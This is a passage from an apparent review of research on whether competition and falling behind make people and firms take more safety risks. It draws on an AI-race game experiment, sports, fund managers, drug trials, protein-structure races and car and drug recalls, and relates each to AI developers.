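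Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. But at the end of the race, a winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who had always chosen it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback, and one player's setback did not harm the other.

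Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. But a single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, so a tiny advantage decided who won, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe choice carried at most a 10 percent chance of a setback.

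The researchers pre-registered two predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and players' willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their gambling choices did not predict how often they did so.

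Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group but 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

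The data supported neither prediction, so the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The strongest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the chance to about 70 percent.

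Part of this may reflect pairs who were careless throughout, rather than players reacting to each other. In the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds rise by a factor of 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.057, narrowly missing statistical significance) and about 1.8 for those who had just chosen Unsafe. If players do copy each other, caution can spread as well as risk, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because they expect their rivals to respond.

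### Did falling behind make players less careful?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. A player's position depended only on earlier choices, so anyone a full step ahead had chosen Unsafe two more times than their rival. Players in front therefore tended to be those already inclined to choose Unsafe. The Zurich experiment on investment avoided this problem because a computer chose at random who started behind.

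In the simple analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The full analysis lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Its coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player is ahead:

| Choices in the previous round | Ignoring the player's first-round choice | Allowing for the player's first-round choice |
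|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +23% | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on the first row, which covers players who had just chosen Safe. If one of these players would otherwise choose Unsafe 58 percent of the time, being a step ahead lowers the chance to 51 or 52 percent. This result is barely significant when the analysis controls for the first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices. The difference between the two cases is statistically clearer than the first result alone (p = 0.016 and 0.011).

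The rules also gave players who had fallen behind an unusual reason to choose Unsafe. Losers faced no setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, losing on purpose could even be advantageous. Of the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared, the best at this level of risk was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, this left the player half a step behind and therefore out of danger. An AI company in second place has no such protection, because its system can also cause a disaster.

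Everyone in the experiment had one rival and competed for the same prize. The results therefore can't separate the effect of competition on Unsafe play from the effect of the extra points, which would have tempted someone playing alone too.

### Gambling within reach of a medal

Weightlifting gives a cleaner measure of how position affects risk, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the best successful attempt in each counts. A heavier weight earns a better score but is harder to lift. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different points in the same competition, so differences in talent don't explain the results.

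Lifters took the least risk in first place. They attempted steadily heavier weights as their rank dropped to sixth, where they attempted at least 1.8 kilograms more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler method, which accounts less well for the effect of earlier attempts, gives a difference of 0.9 kilograms. Below sixth place, lifters took less risk again, and from about eighteenth place their risk-taking was no different from the leader's.

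This and two more detailed results match the theory that competitors who are behind take the most risk while they can still catch up. Apart from first and second place, the neighbouring ranks that differed most were third and fourth, and fourth place just misses a medal. Lifters also attempted 1.2 kilograms more when the athlete ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less when the reverse was true.

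However, lifters who fell behind took only slightly more risk. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by a little over one percentage point, so the additional 1.8 kilograms reduced a sixth-place lifter's chance by about two points. By comparison, about 60 percent of third attempts at the first lift fail anyway.

A laboratory contest by Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) also found that people who were behind took more risk than those ahead, but in the laboratory, risk kept rising with the distance to the leader. The difference may arise because a lifter in twentieth place has almost no chance of a medal, while a laboratory player may still be one lucky draw from winning.

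### When rivals are close

The weightlifting data separate the effect of a tight contest from the effect of being behind. Genakos and Pagliero called a contest tough for a lifter if more than half of the competitors had scores within 10 kilograms of the lifter's own. Lifters in tough contests attempted heavier weights, whatever their rank, and were about 14 percentage points less likely to succeed at any given weight.

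That second effect is much larger than the harm from the laggards' extra risk. It probably comes from psychological pressure, since lifters also did worse near the top of the ranking and at the most prestigious championships, and tiredness didn't explain the pattern. If something similar happens at AI companies, close competition could cause accidents even where nobody decides to lower a safety standard, because people make more mistakes under pressure. Weightlifting is only weak evidence for this, though, because a lift lasts seconds, while an engineer testing a model can usually check the work again.

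In motor racing, taking risks can injure other people. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, in which drivers collect points over a season. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close enough behind them in the standings to overtake them. This threat from behind mattered more than the chance to pass someone ahead. So the pressure to take risks fell on drivers with a position to lose, including some who were doing well.

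A study of Formula One had a similar result. According to Greve, a scholar of organisations, it found that drivers of similar age collide especially often when they also have similar status. Such collisions are also more common when the drivers are highly ranked and the season is nearly over. This is closer to the neck-and-neck case than the weightlifting result for laggards is, and the rival suffers part of the damage.

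But relative position doesn't always matter. O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, studied the play-off that decides the NASCAR championship and found that accidents increased for drivers in general once it began, however close they were to the leaders. One possible reason is that drivers share a track, so if a few of them race more aggressively, everyone near them is more likely to crash. Crash counts therefore don't reliably show who chose to take a risk.

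Close contests can also increase effort. Waddell (2017), in *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination*, studied sporting tournaments that remove the weakest competitors partway through. Competitors performed better when they were in danger of elimination. Most of the improvement came from greater effort, and only 23 percent came from taking more risk. The effects were concentrated among those closest to elimination and among the less able.

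### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

Mutual fund managers, who invest money on behalf of many savers, compete in yearly rankings. New money flows mainly to the funds with the best results, and managers' pay often depends on rank. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article by Keith Brown and Laura Starks in the business magazine strategy+business, describes a possible bonus scheme. Managers in the top quarter receive a bonus equal to a full year's salary, those in the next quarter receive half as much, and those in the bottom half receive no bonus. A manager just below the middle in the autumn has little to lose from a gamble, because any finish in the bottom half earns the same pay and the savers bear the loss if the gamble fails.

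Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers respond to this incentive. They used data on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and measured risk by volatility, or how much a fund's returns swing from month to month. Funds behind at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were ahead. The pattern was strongest in the final years of the data, when the press paid more attention to rankings.

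The pattern disappeared when Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely. Monthly data had produced the pattern because a fund's returns on one day are related to its returns on the next, which distorts monthly estimates of volatility.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily data from 1999 to 2022 and found that both leading and trailing funds lowered their annual volatility in the second half of the year compared with funds in the middle. Leaders lowered theirs by 0.42 percentage points and laggards by 0.34. Leaders ended up taking less risk than laggards, as the 1996 study had found, but here the gap arose because leaders had become more cautious.

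The same ambiguity affects the AI race experiment. Even if its players did choose Unsafe less often when they were ahead, the reason could be that falling behind made people reckless or that a lead made them careful. If falling behind makes developers reckless, letting laggards catch up might help, but if a lead makes developers careful, narrowing the gap could remove that caution.

How much risk a leading fund took depended heavily on the size of its lead. A fund 10 percentage points ahead of the cut-off for the leading group reduced its volatility by 6.31 percent, and leaders played safer as the end of the year approached. Chen and colleagues explain this with a model in which only the winner gets a prize and everyone can take more risk without penalty. In the model, a leader with one rival should always play safe, but a leader with several should do so only if its lead is large enough,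 because one of the rivals may get lucky.

Suppose all the rivals are equally far behind and take as much risk as they can, and measure the lead in typical swings of luck. The leader's chance of winning is then:

| Lead | One rival: leader plays safe | One rival: leader gambles | Two rivals: leader plays safe | Two rivals: leader gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 57% | 36% | 41% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% | 71% | 63% |

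With a lead of 0.25, adding a second rival makes gambling the better choice. If AI developers faced similar incentives, the leading developer would have less reason to be cautious with a narrow lead over several companies than with the same lead over one.

### From contestants to companies

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, Genakos suggests that a drug company behind in a patent race may explore riskier projects, as a trailing weightlifter attempts a heavier weight. The comparison works for research bets but less well for safety, because a lifter who fails does not hurt the other lifters or the audience. The AI race experiment didn't include harm to others either, so it can't show whether people would be more or less careful with a rival's safety than with their own earnings.

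Contests also lack most of the ordinary reasons to be safe. No customer pays a racing driver extra for avoiding collisions, and a weightlifter can't win by being dependable. The prize is also fixed, while companies can sometimes all profit from a growing market. These differences probably make contests look more dangerous than competition between companies that sell to well-informed buyers.

A company's decisions also involve many people. A safety team, a board or an insurer can stop a gamble that one executive would take, though they may be under the same pressure. How an individual responds to being behind may therefore be a poor guide to how a company responds, unless a few people control the decision to release a product.

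Fund managers are the closest match because they are professionals who take risks with other people's money. Their bonuses encourage laggards to gamble, but in the more recent data the laggards became more cautious. Chen and colleagues suggest that these managers feared losing their jobs, a risk the researchers' model leaves out. If so, a laggard's willingness to gamble depends heavily on what happens when the gamble fails. A developer that expects to go out of business unless it catches up has little to fear from a penalty, while one with a profitable business has more reason to be careful even when it is behind.

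## Drug trials and laboratory science

Drug companies have more in common with AI developers than racing drivers or fund managers do. Both spend years on research, compete to reach the market and can injure the people who use their products. Unlike most AI developers, though, drug companies need a regulator's permission before selling a new product.

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a particular disease. The company usually tests safety in a small group of people in Phase I, effectiveness in a few hundred patients in Phase II, and both in thousands of patients in Phase III.

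This requirement limits how far competition can lower standards, but it covers only the evidence for that approval. A company that runs further trials of an approved drug usually doesn't have to send the FDA the results. It also has some freedom in how it designs a trial and, in practice, whether it publishes the results.

### Companies publish less when a rival succeeds

Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of most Phase II and Phase III trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year. But Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that only about a third of trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019 had results posted within two years.

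Kao's simplest measure of competition is the number of other trials for the same disease in the previous five years, which was 96 for the median trial. Her estimates imply that a trial with twice as many competitors was about 6.5 percentage points less likely to report within two years. The difference was about 6 points for privately funded trials and 4.4 points for publicly funded ones. Public funders have less profit to protect, but their trials show the pattern too, so commercial rivalry probably explains only part of it. Trials for diseases with many competitors may differ in other ways that affect reporting.

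To isolate the effect of competition, Kao examined what happened after the FDA approved a rival's drug for the same disease. She used approvals under priority review, which the FDA reserves for drugs likely to significantly improve on existing treatments. Companies may expect such an approval but can't easily predict its date, because review times vary, with an average of 226 days and a standard deviation of 74.

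Her method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in reporting for diseases with a newly approved rival drug and subtracts the change over the same period for diseases without one. If reporting fell from 42 to 40 percent for the first group but rose from 40 to 43 percent for the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 5 points, because reporting in the first group would presumably have risen by 3 points without the approval.

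Kao's actual result for privately funded trials was close to this invented one. A rival's approval lowered the chance of reporting within two years by about 5 percentage points, or 13 percent of the 41 percent average. Reporting had followed similar trends in both sets of diseases before the approvals, so the approvals plausibly caused the drop. The version published in Management Science, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025), also gives a 13 percent fall.

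Kao found that when a competitor was doing well, reporting fell by a similar amount for projects that companies abandoned and for projects that moved to the next stage. This suggests that companies weren't only hiding bad results. Good results can help a rival, for instance by revealing that a type of drug works against another disease. Publishing too early can also weaken a company's own later patents, because a rival can argue that the invention was already public.

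The law allows fines of $10,000 a day for missing results, or $3.65 million a year. That is small compared with the revenue from a successful drug, such as the $20.7 billion that AbbVie earned from Humira in 2021. The FDA didn't issue its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* reported that the agency had collected no fines. The reporting rule was therefore much weaker than the approval requirement, which can keep a drug off the market. AI developers also decide how much to publish about their safety tests, and Kao's results suggest that a rival's success could make them more secretive if nobody enforces a disclosure rule.

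### Less rigorous trials and altered objectives

Kao also examined whether a rival's approval affected the design of later trials. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so doctors can't give it mainly to healthier patients. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting it, so their hopes are less likely to affect the results. A trial can also compare the drug with an active treatment, which is usually a harder test than comparing it with a placebo.

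| Feature of the trial | Average share of trials | Change after a rival's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 92.1% | −1.5 points |
| Double-blind | 61.9% | −2.5 points |
| Compared with an active treatment | 32.5% | −2.6 points |

All three features became less common, though the result for double-blind trials was only weakly significant. The first row amounts to 15 fewer randomised trials in every thousand, so UCLA Anderson Review overstates the result when it describes trials in highly competitive markets as "much less likely" to be randomised and double-blind. Kao suggests that regulators' expectations probably limited the change, which would mean that the approval requirement was working as intended.

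Competition for patients can make a large randomised trial harder to run, so companies may not have weakened their trials on purpose. However, the results held when Kao controlled for the number of patients, and a shortage of patients wouldn't explain why fewer trials were double-blind.

A company can also run a good trial and then describe it misleadingly. It has to register the trial's objectives in advance, but it can edit the record later. If a heart drug fails to reduce deaths, the company could replace that objective with lowering blood pressure. Researchers call this outcome switching. Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025), in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures*, found that companies facing intense competition made more extensive changes to their stated objectives and were more likely to link their results to scientific papers with a positive tone.

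Some of these changes may have been legitimate. The University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* notes that trial records sometimes need correcting, so the amount of editing doesn't show how often companies misled readers.

Rathee and her co-authors, unlike Kao, found that competition made companies publish sooner. According to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025), an increase in competition of one standard deviation went with publication 47 days earlier. The studies used different samples and measures, which may explain the conflict, but the effect on speed remains uncertain. Their findings on quality agree more closely, as both found that competition made the public evidence less reliable, either because results were missing or because companies had changed what the trial was supposed to test.

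A lead over competitors may also make a company more open about its trial results. *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, by Capkun and Wang, describes a study they conducted with two colleagues of trials from 2008 to 2014. Companies were less likely to publish when others had already published results on the same conditions, especially where competition was strong. The effect was weaker for companies whose research was further along than their competitors', perhaps because rivals had less time to use what those companies revealed.

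### When one drug pulls ahead

The FDA sometimes creates a visible leader among drugs still in development. Since 2012, it has given a Breakthrough Therapy designation to drugs for serious conditions when early evidence suggests they are much better than existing treatments. These drugs get extra help from the FDA and are more likely to be approved, and sooner.

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, used 426 of these designations to study how rivals respond to falling behind. They checked whether other companies with Phase II projects for the same disease went on to Phase III. Going on is expensive, since the median Phase III trial costs $21.4 million, compared with $8.6 million for Phase II. Rivals' share prices fell when the FDA announced the designations, which suggests that investors hadn't expected them.

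Rivals were more likely to continue when few projects targeted the disease and less likely when many did. This fits the Schumpeterian effect, in which tough competition discourages laggards. The same pattern appeared for diseases with no approved drug, where companies had been most evenly matched before the designation.

Rivals already using a technology found in the designated drug were less far behind, so they were also more likely to continue, in both crowded and uncrowded markets. The response to Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug that received the designation in 2013, shows why. Most earlier treatments used interferon, took six to twelve months and cured around 45 percent of patients. Harvoni cured over 95 percent in 12 weeks. Companies then started more than 30 new hepatitis C projects, of which over half shared at least one of Harvoni's biological targets and only one used interferon.

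Rivals with more to lose also competed harder. After a designation, companies that already sold a drug for the disease bought more businesses and borrowed more, while other rivals made fewer acquisitions and saved cash.

Kao, by contrast, found that a rival's approval had no clear effect on whether projects reached the next stage. An approval is a different event from an early designation, and her average combines crowded and uncrowded diseases, where companies may respond in opposite ways. Rao (2015), in *Strategic R&D Investment Decisions in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, studied Phase III projects at 15 large companies between 1995 and 2008. Companies were less likely to continue a project after the FDA approved a competitor's drug and more likely to continue after it rejected one. This suggests that a company that is behind may give up once its rival reaches the market, even if it would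 have kept going while the rival's drug was still in development.

Drug companies don't necessarily match changes in their rivals' research spending, however. Cockburn and Henderson tested for this in *Racing to Invest?*, using internal data from ten major companies. After accounting for events that affected the whole industry, such as new scientific opportunities, they found that one company's research spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals got good results, probably because it could learn from them. In a pure race for a single prize, a rival's success should instead have left less to discover.

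Cockburn and Henderson caution that weak correlations don't rule out strategic behaviour. If one company responds to a rival by spending more and another by dropping out, the two may cancel out in the average. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's results, which differ between crowded and uncrowded diseases, show how this could happen.

These studies measure whether companies keep investing, not whether they take more risks with patients. A laggard that moves to Phase III may have a promising drug, or it may be gambling on a poor one. Either way, the drug has to meet the FDA's standard before the company can sell it for that disease.

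### Waiting for a rival's results

Publication rules can also slow research down. In 2017 the FDA expanded and clarified the rules on reporting trial results. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found that the share of Phase II trials with results published within two years then rose from 68 to 78 percent. Reporting of unsuccessful trials, which companies had been especially reluctant to publish, rose from 60 to 75 percent.

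Trials also slowed down. The median length of a Phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase I trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to below 50 percent. Cancer trials that had been running for two years used fewer than four sites on average, down from about eight.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that companies were waiting to learn from each other, and use a simple model to show why better disclosure could encourage such waiting. Suppose a trial costs 20 and has a 50 percent chance of leading to a drug worth 100, so starting now is worth 30 on average. A rival is testing a similar drug. If the rival succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 90 percent. If the rival fails, it falls to 10 percent and the trial is no longer worth running. Waiting for the rival's result reduces the project's value by a tenth, but it is still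 worth 31.5 on average, slightly more than starting now.

If the rival has a 60 percent chance of publishing, waiting is worth 29.7, so the company starts now. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 30.6, so the company waits. The decision changes at about 67 percent. These numbers are invented and leave out competition for customers, which can give the company another reason to wait. If only one drug can be profitable, the company may prefer to find out whether its rival has failed before paying for a trial.

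The trial data support this explanation in two ways. Companies were more likely to start a Phase II trial after drugs that worked by a similar mechanism had succeeded, and less likely after such drugs had failed. After the 2017 change, but not before it, they were also less likely to start one when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. The slowdown itself is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing trials before and after the change, and rising costs or new technology could also have caused it.

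This resembles the model by Choi and colleagues in which each firm wants its rival to release a risky technology first. Openness may therefore slow a race, as Gan's model predicts, but a company that waits isn't necessarily being more careful. It may be saving money while patients in another company's trials take the first risk. If the drug works, the delay also makes patients wait longer for it.

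### Racing to publish protein structures

Scientists also compete to publish first. Spending longer on a project can improve the work, but another team may publish the same discovery in the meantime. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this trade-off affects research on the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules.

When the risk of another team publishing first is high enough, a scientist can do better by publishing a weaker version sooner. Suppose a project is worth 70 after six months of work and 90 after twelve, but nothing if another team publishes first. If the risk of losing the race is 1 percent a month, working for twelve months is worth about 80 on average and stopping at six is worth about 66. If the risk is 5 percent a month, working for twelve months is worth about 49 and stopping at six is worth about 51.

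In Hill and Stein's model, the most important projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the work that matters most. To test this, they used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. They measured each structure's potential as it would have appeared before the work was done, because its later importance could depend on the quality of that work.

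The results matched the model. Structures with more potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality. This is more direct evidence of cutting corners than most of the drug research, because the study measured both speed and quality.

Important structures might also be harder to determine, which could lower their quality even without a race. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these scientists' important structures should have dropped just as much. Instead, the links between potential, speed and quality were weaker, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the problem. The links may not have disappeared, though, and these scientists may have differed in other ways.

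The prize for winning was smaller than in the example. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams in the same field that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although winners received more attention. If losing teams in the example kept 80 percent of their project's value, working for twelve months would be better even with a 5 percent monthly risk. Competition can apparently lower quality even when the loser keeps a good part of the reward, although the example suggests that a bigger prize for being first would lower it further.

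The study compares projects that attract more or less competition, not teams that are ahead or behind, so it doesn't show how the size of a lead affects haste. Its most relevant lesson for AI is that the most important work may also be the most rushed. If AI developers behave similarly, they could cut testing most before their most important releases, especially where no regulator sets a minimum standard.

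### Weaker evidence or injured patients

These studies of competition mostly measured harm to the evidence. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971. That is a real loss to science, but it isn't a count of people harmed. Kao didn't count injuries, and neither did Rathee and her co-authors, whereas researchers who studied English hospitals counted deaths.

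Trials by the drug company Merck showed that its painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but the company withheld the findings for years. According to Kao, Merck worried that doctors would compare Vioxx unfavourably with Celebrex, a competing drug made by Pfizer. By the time Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, 80 million patients had used it.

Merck's secrecy also delayed safety work on Celebrex, the competing drug. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer stopped its existing Celebrex trials and began studying the drug's safety, which it could have done sooner if Merck had published its findings. FDA approval hadn't prevented Merck from withholding them, because some of the important evidence came from trials Merck ran after approval. Vioxx is a single, notorious case, so it doesn't show how often competition leads companies to hide a danger.

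*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a broader measure of patient harm. It studies the 2007 law that required companies to publish trial results. A summary by NEOMA (2025), Lee's business school, reports that serious side effects, including hospital stays, disability and death, fell by 50 percent for drugs developed between 2007 and 2017. Companies could learn from each other's failures and abandon dangerous or ineffective drugs earlier.

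But the law also slowed the growth in new trials. For 20 of the world's deadliest and most disabling diseases, the researchers compared companies that had sharply reduced this growth with companies that had kept it fairly steady. They estimated that patients would have gained 7.6 million more years of healthy life if the companies that cut back had matched the others. Many other things affect patients' health over such a long period, so both this figure and the fall in side effects are uncertain.

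Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of openness, not rivalry. Kao found that a rival's success makes companies less open, so if openness did make drugs safer, competition could hurt patients. But that inference combines two separate studies, and neither measured whether closer competition led to more patient injuries.

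## Car recalls

Recalls are a more direct measure of dangerous products than missing trial results are. When a car manufacturer learns of a safety fault, it notifies owners and repairs their cars for free. The number of recalls depends both on how many faults a manufacturer's cars have and on how readily it admits them. If recalls rose under closer competition, it could be because manufacturers were cutting corners or because they were quicker to admit faults.

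*Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024) shows how much openness about recalls can matter. It compares recalls from 2004 to 2020 for car models sold in both the United States and China. When manufacturers recalled a model in the United States, they recalled it in China only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the cars, since it was wider for models built in China than for imports. But in Taiwan, where manufacturers must repeat any foreign recall that applies to cars there, the rate was above 74 percent from 2008 to 2016. The gap in China also shrank after a 2012 rule required manufacturers to tell Chinese regulators about their foreign recalls.

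Geng and Shi's model explains why a manufacturer might stay silent. Let *L* be what a recall costs in repairs and lost sales, and *K* the extra penalty if someone exposes a hidden fault. A recall costs *L* for certain. Hiding the fault costs *L* + *K* with probability *q*, the chance of exposure, and otherwise costs nothing. The manufacturer therefore does better by recalling the car when

*q* > *L*/(*L* + *K*).

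If *L* is $50 million and *K* is $100 million, the carmaker recalls the car when the chance of exposure is above one third. If buyers become quicker to switch to a rival after bad news, and *L* rises to $100 million, it recalls the car only when that chance is above one half. In this example, tougher competition reduces the number of recalls without making any car safer, though the effect would weaken if buyers punished a cover-up more than a recall.

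Other research suggests that recalls partly reflect managers' decisions. *Motor vehicle recalls* (Bates, Oliver and colleagues, 2004) found that European and American manufacturers had recall rates nearly three times those of East Asian ones, and considered why some companies might recall cars more readily than others. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls but not involuntary ones. If coverage had changed product quality, it should have affected both.

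### Waiting for a rival's bad news

Rivalry can also affect when a manufacturer admits a fault. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, found that car recalls come in clusters, with one company's recall prompting others soon afterwards. The sample covered 3,117 recalls over 48 years, according to MotorBiscuit's *Why are recall announcements being delayed by automakers*. How far a company's share price fell depended on its place in the cluster. Mendoza College of Business' *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* reports that some manufacturers timed their recalls to limit the fall, which caused unnecessary delays.

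In the researchers' model, a manufacturer that knows about a fault compares the share-price penalty for a recall with the cost of leaving the car on the road. The penalty for recalling first grows with the time since the last cluster of recalls, which gives the manufacturer more reason to stay silent. The cost of waiting also grows, and eventually the manufacturer recalls the car whatever its rivals do.

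An invented example shows how the number of rivals could affect when a manufacturer announces a recall. Suppose a recall costs the manufacturer $100 million in share value if it goes first and $60 million if it follows a rival, and each week of waiting costs $10 million. Waiting a week is worthwhile if the chance that some rival will announce a recall that week is above 25 percent. If each rival independently has a 6 percent chance of doing so, the combined chance is 22 percent with four rivals and 27 percent with five, so adding the fifth rival makes waiting worthwhile.

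This resembles Choi and colleagues' release model, in which each firm wants the other to go first. The danger differs because people are already driving the faulty cars while the manufacturers wait. Clusters of recalls can also form when several manufacturers buy the same faulty part, so a cluster alone doesn't prove that any manufacturer delayed its recall.

Regulators can't easily check whether a manufacturer delayed a recall, because the US road safety regulator doesn't require manufacturers to report when they first learned of a fault. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, told Mendoza College of Business that such a requirement might discourage delays. AI developers could likewise hold back news of a fault until a rival reports one, unless they have to record when they found it.

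Getting companies to come forward themselves may also help prevent later faults. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), Haunschild and Rhee found that car manufacturers learned better from recalls they chose to make than from recalls regulators imposed. A regulator that orders a recall may therefore get dangerous cars repaired without doing much to prevent the next fault. But companies that volunteer may already be better at learning.

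### Faults made in a hurry

Some faults arise because a factory is running too hard. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* (Shah, Ball and Netessine, 2017) linked seven years of production data from North American assembly lines to later recalls for manufacturing faults, excluding design faults. A car from a plant running above 100 percent of its capacity had more than eight additional recalls, at a cost of $167 million. The researchers wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that a plant can work perfectly well up to about 98 percent of capacity, but beyond that it has to rely on measures such as overtime.

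Four more factory-installed options, such as different seats or sound systems, were also associated with two additional recalls and $46.2 million in costs. Making several models on one assembly line raised recalls only when the plant was very busy. Spare capacity apparently lets a plant handle that variety without making more mistakes.

These results support the idea that speed can make products less safe even if nobody decides to lower a standard, but they don't show that rivalry was the cause. *Higher Factory Utilization Leads to More Auto Recalls* notes that many American manufacturers were using overtime and extra shifts to meet growing demand. A plant may be overworked because its cars are popular, so the company with the best-selling model could be at greater risk than one struggling to catch up. The $167 million leaves out any harm to drivers and passengers, so overtime could be profitable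 for a manufacturer without being worthwhile for society as a whole.

### Whether tougher competition means more defects

No study seems to directly relate the strength of competition between car manufacturers to defects in their cars. The closest is a preliminary draft by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, which covers 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Recalls were more likely at firms with a larger market share and at firms in industries where a few companies made most of the sales. This supports the view that competition improves safety, because firms with little competition can let quality slip without losing many customers. But the result combines very different industries, and it doesn't show whether these firms made worse products or were more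 willing to recall them.

The same draft gives some evidence that companies in trouble take more risk. Firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, had more recalls, perhaps because they cut quality to avoid immediate bankruptcy. Recalls were also more common where the chief executive earned much more than the executives one level below, which increases the reward for promotion. Firms that spent more on research and development relative to their size had fewer recalls. This suggests that improving a product doesn't always conflict with making it safer, though research and development spending isn't the same as safety effort.

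Kini and colleagues also found that the recalling company's shares lost 1.72 percent of their value on average, or about $286 million, in the days around the announcement. Rivals' shares fell slightly too, perhaps because investors expected tighter rules for the whole industry. Shares of the recalling company's main suppliers fell by 1.23 percent. A company has little reason to consider these losses to others when deciding how much to spend on safety, even though they give its rivals a reason to want it to be careful.

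A study of drug manufacturing tests the effect of competition more directly and finds the opposite. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) measured how many approved products competed with each other. The study covered 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018). The maker of a generic drug must show that it is equivalent to the original before selling it, but managers have some freedom in how they run the factory. For instance, the rules require them to train workers but don't specify how rigorously.

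The study separated recalls by how much choice managers had. Companies had little choice but to recall a drug if a fault could kill or injure patients, but managers had more say over minor faults, such as small labelling mistakes. Tougher competition was associated with more of the serious recalls and fewer of the minor ones. The researchers think competition lowered manufacturing quality and also made managers less willing to report faults they could overlook. That is more plausible than competition making factories more careless about dangerous faults but more careful about labels. A count of all recalls would have partly hidden the rise in serious ones.

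Patients can do little to punish this kind of corner-cutting. Ishitani's *In Defense of the Middleman* explains that people assume generic versions of a drug are interchangeable and rely on wholesalers and retailers to choose good ones. These middlemen can see more of a drug's quality than patients can, but may prefer a lower-quality product. If buyers notice the price but not the quality, a company gains more from making its drug cheaper than from making it more carefully.

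### Garages that compete to be lenient

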